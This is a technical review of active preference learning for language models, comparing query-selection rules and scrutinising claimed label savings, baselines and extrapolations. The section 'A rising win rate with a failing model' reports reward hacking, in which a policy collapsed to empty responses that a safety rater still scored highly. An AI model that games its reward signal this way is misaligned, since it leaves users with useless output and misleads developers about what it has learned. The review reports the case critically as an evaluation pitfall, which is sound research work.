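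The rater was an eight-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork. It always chose the summary it scored higher, so its labels contained no random noise. The same model also scored the final policies. The researchers ran every experiment three times.

SEA did better than both offline training and passive online training at all three model sizes. With DPO, it reached the same win rates as passive online DPO with a fifth to a half of the queries. It also did better with two other training losses, IPO and SLiC. IPO pushes the gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios toward a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. On the 1B model, though, active selection helped much more with DPO than with either alternative.

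Liu and colleagues also tested two rival methods with DPO. XPO explores by adding an optimistic term to the loss. Active Preference Learning (APL), from Muldrew and colleagues, selects pairs using the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. On the 1B model, APL learned much faster than passive sampling, but this advantage shrank as model size increased and had almost disappeared at 6.9B. XPO ended slightly ahead of passive sampling at 1B and behind it at the larger sizes.

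Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods with the settings recommended in the original papers, whose experiments had only a few large rounds of data collection. Those settings may not suit a system that updates after every 128 prompts, so these results do not show that the rival methods are bound to fail on large models.

The results for methods other than SEA also changed with the rater. In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries, which made the learning curves noisier. APL learned quickly at first but was overtaken by passive sampling, while XPO finished ahead of passive sampling. SEA still learned fastest and finished highest. This is useful evidence for SEA because a language model judge is closer to a human rater than a fixed scoring function is, but no people rated the summaries in this experiment.

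### Which parts of SEA help

SEA combines active selection with pseudo-labels from its own reward model. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues trained seven variants on the 1B model with DPO.

| Variant | Choice of pairs | Pseudo-labels | Source of the final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive | No | Trained policy |
| 2 | Active | No | Trained policy |
| 3 (SEA) | Active | Yes | Trained policy |
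| 4 | Passive | No | Best of several from the trained policy |
| 5 | Active | No | Best of several from the trained policy |
| 6 | Active | Yes | Best of several from the trained policy |
| 7 | Active | No | Best of several from the starting model |

Variant 2 did better than variant 1, and variant 3 did better still. Variants 4, 5 and 6 improved in the same order. Active selection therefore helped even without pseudo-labels, whether the system returned the policy's own response or used the reward model to pick one. This is stronger evidence for active selection than the overall comparison, in which SEA benefits from both active selection and pseudo-labels.

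But no variant combined passive selection with pseudo-labels, so we can't tell how much of SEA's total advantage a developer could get by choosing pairs at random and also training on the reward model's predictions.

Like the system of Dwaracherla and colleagues, Variant 7 trains a reward model but never trains the policy. It stopped improving once the reward model converged, because its candidates never got better.

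### Three rules during learning and afterwards

Liu and colleagues used the 1B model again and replaced SEA's selection rule. They measured performance during learning by how often the responses in the queries beat reference responses. To evaluate the final policy, they regularly tested the latest version on a fixed set of new prompts.

| Rule | Responses shown during learning | Policy on new prompts |
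|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Third |
| Mixed rule | Between the other two | Best |
| Infomax | Worst | Second |

The first column is what we would expect from the rules' goals. The second is more interesting because infomax and double Thompson sampling rank in the opposite order from what Dwaracherla and colleagues found.

Liu and colleagues attribute the ranking of the final policies to the value of informative pairs and to the weaker DPO gradients from pairs of similar quality. They did not test either explanation, which they could have done, for example, by measuring the gradients or training a separate reward model on each rule's pairs.

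The argument about gradients needs qualifying here because the rater was deterministic. Even a tiny difference in score produced the same label every time, so labels on near-ties could not cancel out. At the start of training, when the policy's implicit rewards were all zero, the factor $|p-\sigma(\Delta)|$ in the DPO update was 0.5 for every pair, however close the two scores were. Similar quality alone therefore could not make the first updates smaller, and the two responses would also have had to be similar in wording.

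### The same trade-off in a control task

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) compared the two goals outside language modelling. The learner had to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. A simulated rater compared whole attempts using the task's built-in reward.

In each round, the learner draws a random reward function, trains a policy for it, and compares attempts by this policy with attempts by the previous one. The version designed for low cumulative regret centres the draw on the current reward estimate, as Thompson sampling does. The pure-exploration version centres the draw on zero, so the estimate of which behaviour is good does not influence what the learner tries. Past comparisons still determine how widely the draw varies in each direction.

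For example, suppose the past comparisons have differed in the pole's angle but hardly at all in the cart's speed. The draw then varies most in the weight on speed, so the next policy will mostly be optimized to make the cart very fast or very slow, depending on the sign of that weight. The fast policy and the slow one may both balance the pole badly, but comparing them shows whether speed matters.

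After 30 rounds, the pure-exploration version's final policy was competitive with one trained on the true reward, but its policies performed poorly during training. It used at most 150 preference labels, while the learner with the true reward queried that reward about 4.9 million times. The low-regret version was also competitive with training on the true reward, and it performed well during training. Pure exploration therefore had an obvious disadvantage on this task and no obvious advantage. The task may be too easy to reveal an advantage, since both versions came close to the best achievable result.

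The guarantees do not favour pure exploration either. With $d$ reward features and $T$ rounds, and leaving out logarithms, they are

$$\text{cumulative regret} \lesssim \sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}, \qquad \text{final shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa d^3}{T}},$$

where the first bound is for the low-regret version, the second is for pure exploration, and $\kappa$ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid. Dividing the first bound by $T$ gives the second, so the average policy of the low-regret version has a guarantee of the same order as the final policy of the other. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two goals need separate algorithms.

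Choosing which attempts to label had a clearer effect. In a third variant, the learner collects pairs of attempts without labels until labelling them all would double the determinant of its information matrix. It then requests labels for the most informative pairs and stops when it has as much information as labelling each pair once would give. For both goals, this variant needed the fewest labels and still produced a competitive policy.

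### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing nine ways of choosing pairs in a system called ActiveUltraFeedback. The candidate responses come from a fixed pool of 30 models, and the policy being trained writes none of them. The learner works through about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, chooses one pair of responses for each, and updates a reward model used only to guide the selection.

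The judge is a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters. It rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average wins. To avoid ties, the system averages the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. The judge agreed with human annotations from AlpacaEval about 63% of the time.

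The researchers trained a new reward model on each finished dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. They also trained a policy on each dataset with DPO and tested it on school mathematics, instruction following, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The reward model and the policy both started from the same eight-billion-parameter model.

Besides the bandit rules, the experiments included four simpler methods. One picks pairs at random. UltraFeedback's own method has the judge rate four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen, from Geng and colleagues, pairs responses from a small and a large Qwen 3 model without rating them.

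The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The third column averages the three benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | DPO policy, four benchmarks | DPO policy without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model | Responses rated per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 | 2 |
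| MaxMin | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 30 |
| Random pairs | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback's method | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 | 4 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 | 2 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 | 2 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as significant. By this standard, the policies produced by infomax and double Thompson sampling did not differ significantly, and both were worse than the policy produced by random pairs. Infomax produced a much better reward model than double Thompson sampling, but not a significantly better one than random pairs did. The two rules for low regret, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, were significantly worse than random pairs for both the policy and the reward model.

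The large-gap rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, did well on both, but their gains in the table may be too high. When the researchers repeated each rule with five random seeds, the policy gained an average of 11.4 points with double reverse Thompson sampling and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, less than in the table but still far more than the 4.6 points with random pairs. For the reward model, the averages were 27.7 and 28.2, almost the same as the 27.8 with random pairs. The evidence that large-gap rules improve a DPO policy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve a reward model.

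### The claim of one-sixth of the annotations

Melikidze and colleagues report equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the large-gap rules produced better policies than 60,000 pairs from random choice, UltraFeedback's method or the older bandit rules. These figures come from training on subsets of the finished datasets. Because the learner chose later pairs with a better reward model, a developer who stopped after 10,000 labels could expect the same result only if the subset consists of the first 10,000 pairs.

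The saving was much smaller for reward models, where the large-gap rules needed about 40,000 pairs, or two-thirds of the labels, to match a full dataset collected without active selection. Random pairs already worked well, which the researchers take as a sign that a reward model benefits more from varied data than from large gaps.

DeltaQwen complicates the claim, because it produced the highest average for DPO without any labels. Its lead over double reverse Thompson sampling came from AlpacaEval 2, and its reward model was by far the worst in the table. Still, the DPO result suggests that developers who only want to run DPO on common tasks may not need active selection if they can get large quality gaps without labels. DeltaQwen would be less useful in a specialist field that the Qwen models handle badly, since nobody checks whether the larger model's response is better.

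The large-gap rules also had an advantage for DPO on three other prompt sets, of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts. The results for reward models were mixed. The original labelled data gave better reward models on the 80,000-prompt set, which came from a dataset designed for reward modelling, and on the 140,000-prompt set, which included the same dataset.

The researchers then replaced DPO with IPO and with SimPO, which adjusts the implicit reward for response length. The large-gap rules remained among the best and needed the fewest pairs to reach their highest scores. DeltaQwen did much worse than with DPO. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better, but only with large datasets. The poor result for double Thompson sampling in the table is therefore partly due to the use of DPO.

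### Why the rankings conflict

The three projects share the names of their rules but not much else.

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | 100 from an unchanged model | 20 from the latest policy | 30 from an unchanged pool of models |
| Labels | Random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities | The higher score always wins | The higher rating always wins |
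| Use of the labels | Picking the best of 100 responses | Training the policy online with DPO | Training a new reward model, or a policy with DPO |
| Infomax against double Thompson sampling | Ahead early, far behind later | Ahead | Ahead for the reward model, about equal for the policy |

Even infomax differed slightly between projects, because each had its own measure of uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues used the width of an interval, which can be large even for near-duplicates. Their version may have sent the judge many pairs of nearly identical responses, which would help explain why infomax trained such a weak policy.

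The most important difference is probably how each project used the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether a reward model could find the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling chose responses in almost the same way, so its labels concerned exactly the distinctions that the test required. A label on two excellent responses helps a reward model find the best one but may barely change a policy trained with DPO. This explanation fits all three projects, but none compared infomax and double Thompson sampling under both uses of the labels. Liu and colleagues' variant 7 kept the policy fixed and returned the best of several responses, but they ran it with only one selection rule.

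The source of the candidates is a second explanation. If the model doesn't change, poor responses keep appearing in the list, and infomax can keep querying them. Suppose a model writes a poor response 10% of the time. A list of 20 then contains at least two poor responses, which infomax could pair, about 61% of the time. If training reduces the rate of poor responses to 1%, this happens less than 2% of the time. An improving policy thus protects infomax from its main weakness, which is consistent with Asghari and colleagues later using infomax in a system that updates the policy online. An improving policy also makes a broadly accurate reward model more valuable, because the learner will have to score responses it hasn't seen yet.

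Liu and colleagues tested only part of this explanation. Their variants show that leaving the model unchanged limits the quality of the final responses, but not that it changes the ranking of the rules. The results of Melikidze and colleagues suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Their candidates also came from unchanged models, yet double Thompson sampling had no significant advantage over infomax on either test.

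The third explanation, that similar pairs give a weak training signal, has the most direct support. In the datasets of Melikidze and colleagues, the large-gap rules kept strong responses, as double Thompson sampling did, but paired them with much weaker ones. The resulting DPO policies were far better. The rules also differ in which responses they choose and how varied those responses are, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the quality gap. A cleaner test would keep the winning responses fixed and change only the losing ones.

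Label noise alone can't explain the conflict. Choosing near-ties should work worst when labels are random, yet double Thompson sampling won in the only one of the three comparisons with random labels. It did worse in the other two, where the higher-scoring response was always preferred. A deterministic judge can still be wrong about which of two strong responses is better, so a policy trained on its labels for close pairs may learn the judge's quirks. This could have hurt double Thompson sampling in ActiveUltraFeedback, where the benchmarks did not use the same judge. It is less likely to explain the result in SEA, where the same reward model provided the labels and scored the results.

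## How many labels are saved, and against what baseline

Reported savings in labels range from none to tenfold, and one projection reaches a thousandfold. Much of this spread comes from how researchers measure the saving. The usual calculation fixes a level of performance $w$, such as a 60% win rate over the starting model, and divides the numbers of queries that two methods need to reach it:

$$S(w) = \frac{n_{\text{baseline}}(w)}{n_{\text{new}}(w)}.$$

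If random selection needs 30,000 queries and an active rule needs 10,000, the saving is threefold, or two-thirds of the labels.

The result depends on the level we fix, as an invented example shows.

| Labels | Passive sampling | Active rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 55% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 60% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 69% |
| 40,000 | 69% | 71% |

The active rule reaches 60% with half as many labels as passive sampling, and 69% with a quarter as many, even though its lead at equal budgets shrinks from 5 points to 2. The saving grows because the passive curve is flattening, so the last few points take many labels. At 71% the saving is undefined, since passive sampling has not reached that level. A large saving can therefore go with a small difference in quality, especially if researchers choose a level that the baseline reaches only near the end of its run.

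### One method, several savings

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) extends SEA so that the learner decides for each prompt whether to request a label. The policy writes 20 responses, and each head of an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are widely split, the learner selects a pair with the mixed rule and asks the rater to label it. If most heads agree, the learner trains the policy on the ensemble's prediction instead. The threshold adapts to the spread of votes in each batch.

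The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B, with the number of labels used so far in brackets. The judge was different from the reward model that supplied the training labels.

| Method | After 100 rounds | After 200 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive online DPO | 37.0% (12,800) | 39.5% (25,600) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| SEA | 40.6% (9,300) | 42.1% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
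| AERO | 40.6% (6,600) | 40.9% (12,500) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO needed 6,600 labels to match the final score that passive DPO reached with 38,400, a saving of about 5.8-fold. SEA needed 9,300 labels to reach almost the same score, so AERO's saving over SEA was only 1.4-fold. SEA itself saved 4.1-fold over passive DPO, so most of AERO's improvement over passive DPO came from techniques that SEA already had.

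AERO's saving over SEA also varies with the level. At 44.4% it is 1.5-fold, but SEA's 42.1% falls between two of AERO's checkpoints, so the saving there could be anywhere from nothing to 1.5-fold. Singhal and colleagues ran the 8B experiment only once, and differences this small could easily change in a second run.

The calculation does not work for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Passive DPO scored 8.9% after 12,800 labels, 10.2% after 38,400 and 8.8% after 64,000. It had therefore already exceeded its final score after a fifth of the labels, which would count as "saving" four-fifths of them compared with itself. AERO had the highest final score, 11.7%, but Singhal and colleagues do not claim a clear winner because SEA and COPO were so close.

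### What the label count leaves out

All three methods in the table processed 128 prompts per round, so AERO used fewer labels without using fewer prompts. However, it generated 256,000 responses in 100 rounds, while passive DPO generated 76,800 in all 300 rounds. At the 40.5% level, AERO therefore generated between five and six additional responses for each label saved.

In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues have 30 models respond to every prompt. If 10,000 selected pairs replace 60,000 random ones, they generate 300,000 responses instead of 120,000, or 3.6 additional responses for each label saved. This is a good trade if a doctor or a programmer would have provided the labels, but less obviously so if the rater is a language model, as it was in their experiments, because then labels and responses both take computing time.

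AERO and SEA train on pseudo-labels as well as real ones, which could save labels even if the learner chose at random which prompts to send to the rater. Neither the SEA experiments nor those of Ji and colleagues tested this, but Singhal and colleagues did. They compared AERO with a variant that sent the same average share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. Over three runs with the 1B model, the original AERO had the higher average win rate at every shared label count. Choosing prompts by disagreement therefore helped beyond the benefit of the pseudo-labels. Both versions used the mixed rule to pick response pairs, so the comparison does not show how much that rule contributed.

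### A tenfold saving over offline training

Asghari and colleagues report a saving of more than tenfold for infomax with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. They took 202,000 different prompts from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, reading comprehension and other tasks. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The learner made one query per training prompt, so no method could use more than 200,000 labels.

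They compared four methods: offline training, periodic training with a new policy after every 25,600 labels, passive online training with an update after every 64 labels, and infomax in the same online loop.

The simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and measured the results. For each evaluation prompt, it computed its probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a policy that had learned nothing would score 50%.

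Infomax needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The researchers built the offline baseline with reasonable care. They tuned all four methods by trial and error, gave them models of about the same size, and let offline training return whichever of its saved policies did best on the tuning prompts. But offline training is still the weakest of the four designs.

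### How much of it comes from infomax

The tenfold figure combines the gain from online updating with the gain from choosing informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues report that the other three methods do much better than offline training and that infomax does best, but they quantify only the combined gain. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of their results, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also reports that periodic and passive online training help but fall short of infomax. The saving from infomax alone must therefore be less than tenfold.

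Because savings multiply, knowing how many labels passive online training needs to match infomax would separate the saving due to online updating from the saving due to infomax. If passive online training needed 60,000 labels to reach the level that infomax reached with 20,000, online updating would account for a 3.3-fold saving and infomax for a further threefold saving. If it needed only 30,000, infomax would save just a third of those labels.

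The comparison between the two online methods is the fairest of the four because they share the same update rules, number of candidates and small constant that keeps training stable. The infomax version scores responses with a small neural network instead of a linear layer, but the researchers found that this change did not help the other methods.

They also say that earlier studies of active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings. Their own tenfold saving looks much larger, but it may not measure the same thing. SEA's two- to fivefold saving, for example, was measured against passive *online* training, so it excludes the benefit of updating online. The part of the tenfold saving that comes from infomax could also be about two- to fivefold.

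Extra generation does not explain the result. Infomax generates 16 responses for each labelled prompt and 16 more for each prompt in a second, unlabelled batch used to train the policy, which comes to about 640,000 responses at 20,000 labels. Offline training generates 400,000 responses for its 200,000 queries and more during policy training.

Waiting for raters could be a bigger obstacle. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, and each round has to finish before the updated policy can generate responses for the next. If raters took an hour per batch, collection would last 13 days, running around the clock. With offline training, all 200,000 queries can go to raters at once.

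Asghari and colleagues mention no repeated runs of the experiment, and they say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that infomax with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. To obtain this figure, they fitted a curve of the following form to the win rates of each method:

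$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the curve passes through 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the win rate approaches 100%. We can check how much the projection depends on $b$ without knowing the fitted values. Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ describe offline training and $a_1$ and $b_1$ describe infomax. The two win rates are equal when $(n_0/a_0)^{b_0} = (n_1/a_1)^{b_1}$, so the number of offline labels that matches $n_1$ infomax labels is

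$$n_0 = a_0\left(\frac{n_1}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0}.$$

The two headline results say that 20,000 infomax labels match 200,000 offline ones, and that one million match one billion. Between these two points, the infomax labels increase 50-fold and the offline labels 5,000-fold. Hence $50^{\,b_1/b_0} = 5{,}000$, which gives

$$\frac{b_1}{b_0} = \frac{\ln 5{,}000}{\ln 50} \approx 2.2.$$

The projection thus requires the exponent for infomax to be about 2.2 times the exponent for offline training, and that ratio to hold far beyond the data. It extrapolates the infomax curve at least fivefold beyond the collected labels and the offline curve 5,000-fold. With the measured tenfold saving at 20,000 labels held fixed, a modest error in the ratio greatly changes the projected saving.

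| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels that match one million infomax labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71-fold |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500-fold |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500-fold |

The shape of the curves is also an assumption. Both approach a win rate of 100%, which would mean that a nine-billion-parameter model could learn to beat its starting version on every prompt. The win rate probably levels off earlier, since some of the starting model's responses are already good.

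Suppose, as an invented example, that both methods have a win rate of 70% at the point where they match, and that the offline exponent is 0.10. The fitted curves then predict a win rate of about 87% for infomax at one million labels and for offline training at one billion. If infomax actually levelled off at 80%, offline training would need only about 11.5 million labels to match it, and the saving would be about 12-fold rather than 1,000-fold. If offline training instead levelled off at a lower win rate than infomax, no number of offline labels would be enough to match infomax, and the saving would be infinite.

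A developer is unlikely to buy a billion labels on responses from an unchanged starting model. Meta collected its million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, with new policies along the way. A developer with a budget of a billion labels would want to know how many infomax saves over periodic or passive online training, which Asghari and colleagues do not project.

### Random pairs as the baseline

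*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection inside the same online DPO loop, so online updating could not explain any difference between them. The comparison used 10,000 examples for each of three settings: harmlessness and helpfulness, both from Anthropic's HH dataset, and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

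The experiments varied the rater, using a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one specialised in safety (Beaver) or one of three GPT-5 models. Each run had 625 training steps of 64 pairs, and each pair was used in four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels. Each combination was run with three random seeds, and the outcome measure was the win rate against the starting model.

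The table counts which method had the higher average win rate in each combination of policy and rater.

| Setting | Combinations | Random ahead | Active ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Many of the differences are within the noise, but nothing here suggests that active selection saves labels. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations rated by a GPT-5 model, sometimes by a wide margin. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, GPT-5-mini gave random selection a win rate of 85.1% and active selection 66.4%, whereas the two were almost equal with Skywork as the rater. For Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, rated by GPT-5, random selection reached 54.7% and active selection 49.0%, which is no better than the starting model.

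Oh and colleagues suggest that modern pretrained models need little steering and that responses from the current policy are informative enough without selection. They may be right, but their experiment tested only one active rule, from Muldrew and colleagues. That rule picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It does not use an ensemble or estimate epistemic uncertainty.

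The second step of this rule has a weakness with DPO. If the implicit reward gap is 3, the policy already gives the favoured response a 95% chance of winning. If the rater agrees, the factor that scales the DPO update is only about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. The policy therefore learns a lot from the rule's pairs only when it is confident and wrong. SEA had also reported that the rule's advantage over passive sampling almost disappeared by 6.9 billion parameters. The results are strong evidence against this rule as a default, but they don't show whether infomax or the mixed rule would beat random pairs in the same system.

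### A rising win rate with a failing model

Oh and colleagues also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, which the rater did not score. Some policies became much worse on these tests while their win rates rose. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver safety model, responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 4 after 300 steps. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Presumably the rater scored empty responses highly because they contain nothing harmful.

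This matters for every saving measured by win rate, because a learner that exploits the rater's mistakes faster will seem to need fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues' sample answers are coherent, so their policy had not collapsed in this way. But they report no test with a different judge, so they have only shown a saving in the labels needed to learn one simulator's preferences.

Active selection seemed to make training steadier for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With random pairs, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points when Beaver was the rater and 12.4 points when DeBERTa was, but it hardly changed under either rater with active selection.

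However, the evidence for this benefit is thin. The 9.6-point fall had a standard deviation of 15.9, about what we would see if one run out of three lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing under either selection rule, all six active runs (three with each rater) would avoid collapse about 9% of the time. On general instructions with Skywork as the rater, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B each lost more than 9 points on average under both rules. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random selection and three times with active selection.

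Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, but the more serious problem is that the rule did not save any labels. If it had saved even one label per cycle from a human rater paid a dollar per label, the extra time would have been worth paying for. If an hour on the graphics processor costs $3, the additional 172 seconds cost about 14 cents.

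### A case where similar rules helped

In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) got a better result on reasoning problems with nearly the same criteria. They compared random selection with selection by entropy, by the certainty of the predicted preference, and by both together. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of their two models started at 23.5% accuracy. After four rounds of labelling, it reached 34.6% with random selection, 36.6% with entropy, 37.3% with certainty and 39.4% with both.

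The combined rule reached 35.9% after three rounds, so it needed at most three-quarters of the labels that random selection used to reach 34.6%. Random selection also trailed the other active rules in every round. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, random selection beat all of them in the first round, but by less than half a percentage point.

The kind of task may explain the difference from the results of Oh and colleagues, though this is untested. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a model that solves only a quarter of the problems will often be confident in a wrong answer. Labeling a confident prediction helps the model most when the prediction is wrong.

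Xu and colleagues' own method, CoAct, did even better on GSM8K, reaching 43.6% after four rounds. But CoAct also trains on the model's own labels and generates new problems, so its lead over random selection does not measure the effect of selection alone.

### Simulated and human raters

Almost all of these savings were measured with simulated raters. Researchers have good reasons to use a simulator, since it is cheap and lets them test every method the same way and repeat the experiment. Melikidze and colleagues chose a language model as the judge for these reasons, and say they do not aim to replace human preferences completely.

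The saving could be smaller with people than with a simulator. A simulator has a single set of preferences, even if its labels are noisy, but people's preferences differ, so a learner may keep asking about pairs on which the raters will always disagree. To guard against this, AERO discards pairs for which the ensemble's predictions are close to 50%. Removing this filter made little difference, but the simulated rater gave no random answers, so the test could not show how the filter would work with people. Singhal and colleagues leave noisy and human feedback to future work.

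Two studies outside language model alignment suggest caution about label savings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for simulated control tasks. No active method beat its random counterpart when crowd-sourced human labels replaced the simulated ones. However, none of the reward models fitted the human labels well, and the method was designed for a single annotator, so the problem may have been learning from several annotators rather than selecting queries.

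*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four selection rules for training classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. No rule reliably beat random sampling. The results were much the same whether people or language models provided the labels, so noise in the human labels was probably not the reason. Selection by entropy came first in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and label source, but its advantage was small.

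No language model trial since March 2026 seems to have had people answer the queries that a learner selected. Such a trial could compare 20,000 labels collected with passive online training against 20,000 collected with infomax. At a dollar per label, this would cost $40,000 and would measure the part of the saving that comes from selection. The trial would not need to repeat the offline baseline, which would cost $200,000 for 200,000 labels and would mostly show the benefit of updating online.

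### The main studies side by side

The following table lists the main studies of language models. None of them collected human labels as the learner chose its queries. Das and colleagues selected pairs from HH, which human raters had labelled earlier. Stored labels reflect real human noise, but they limit the learner to existing pairs, so they cannot be used to test rules that search through fresh responses.

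| Study and method | Goal of the rule | Baseline | Query budget | Rater | Model | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson sampling | Low regret | Passive sampling | 40,000 | Reward model, noisy labels | Gemini Nano, unchanged | About tenfold |
| Liu and colleagues, SEA | Final policy | Passive online DPO | 50,000 | Reward model, no noise | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Two- to fivefold |
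| Mehta and colleagues, AE-Borda | Final policy | DPO on random prompts and responses | Varied | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3-8B | None stated; over 13% better performance |
| Das and colleagues, APO | Final policy | Random pairs | 2,000 | Stored HH labels | Gemma-2B | None stated; won about 60% of comparisons |
| Ji and colleagues, ADPO | Few queries | DPO on all labels | 62,000 | Stored labels | 7B model | About twofold |
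| Melikidze and colleagues, large-gap rules | Final policy | Random pairs and other methods | 60,000 | Qwen 3, 235B | 8B model | Up to sixfold with DPO; about 1.5-fold for reward models |
| Asghari and colleagues, infomax | Final policy | Offline training | 200,000 | Reward model, noisy labels | Gemma, 9B | Over tenfold; 1,000-fold projected |
| Singhal and colleagues, AERO | Final policy | Passive online DPO | 38,400 with the 8B model | Reward model, no noise | Llama and Qwen, 1B to 8B | None stated; 5.8-fold with the 8B model, calculated from its scores |
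| Oh and colleagues, entropy and reward gap | Final policy | Random pairs | About 10,000 | Three reward models, three GPT-5 models | Four models, 1.7B to 7B | None |
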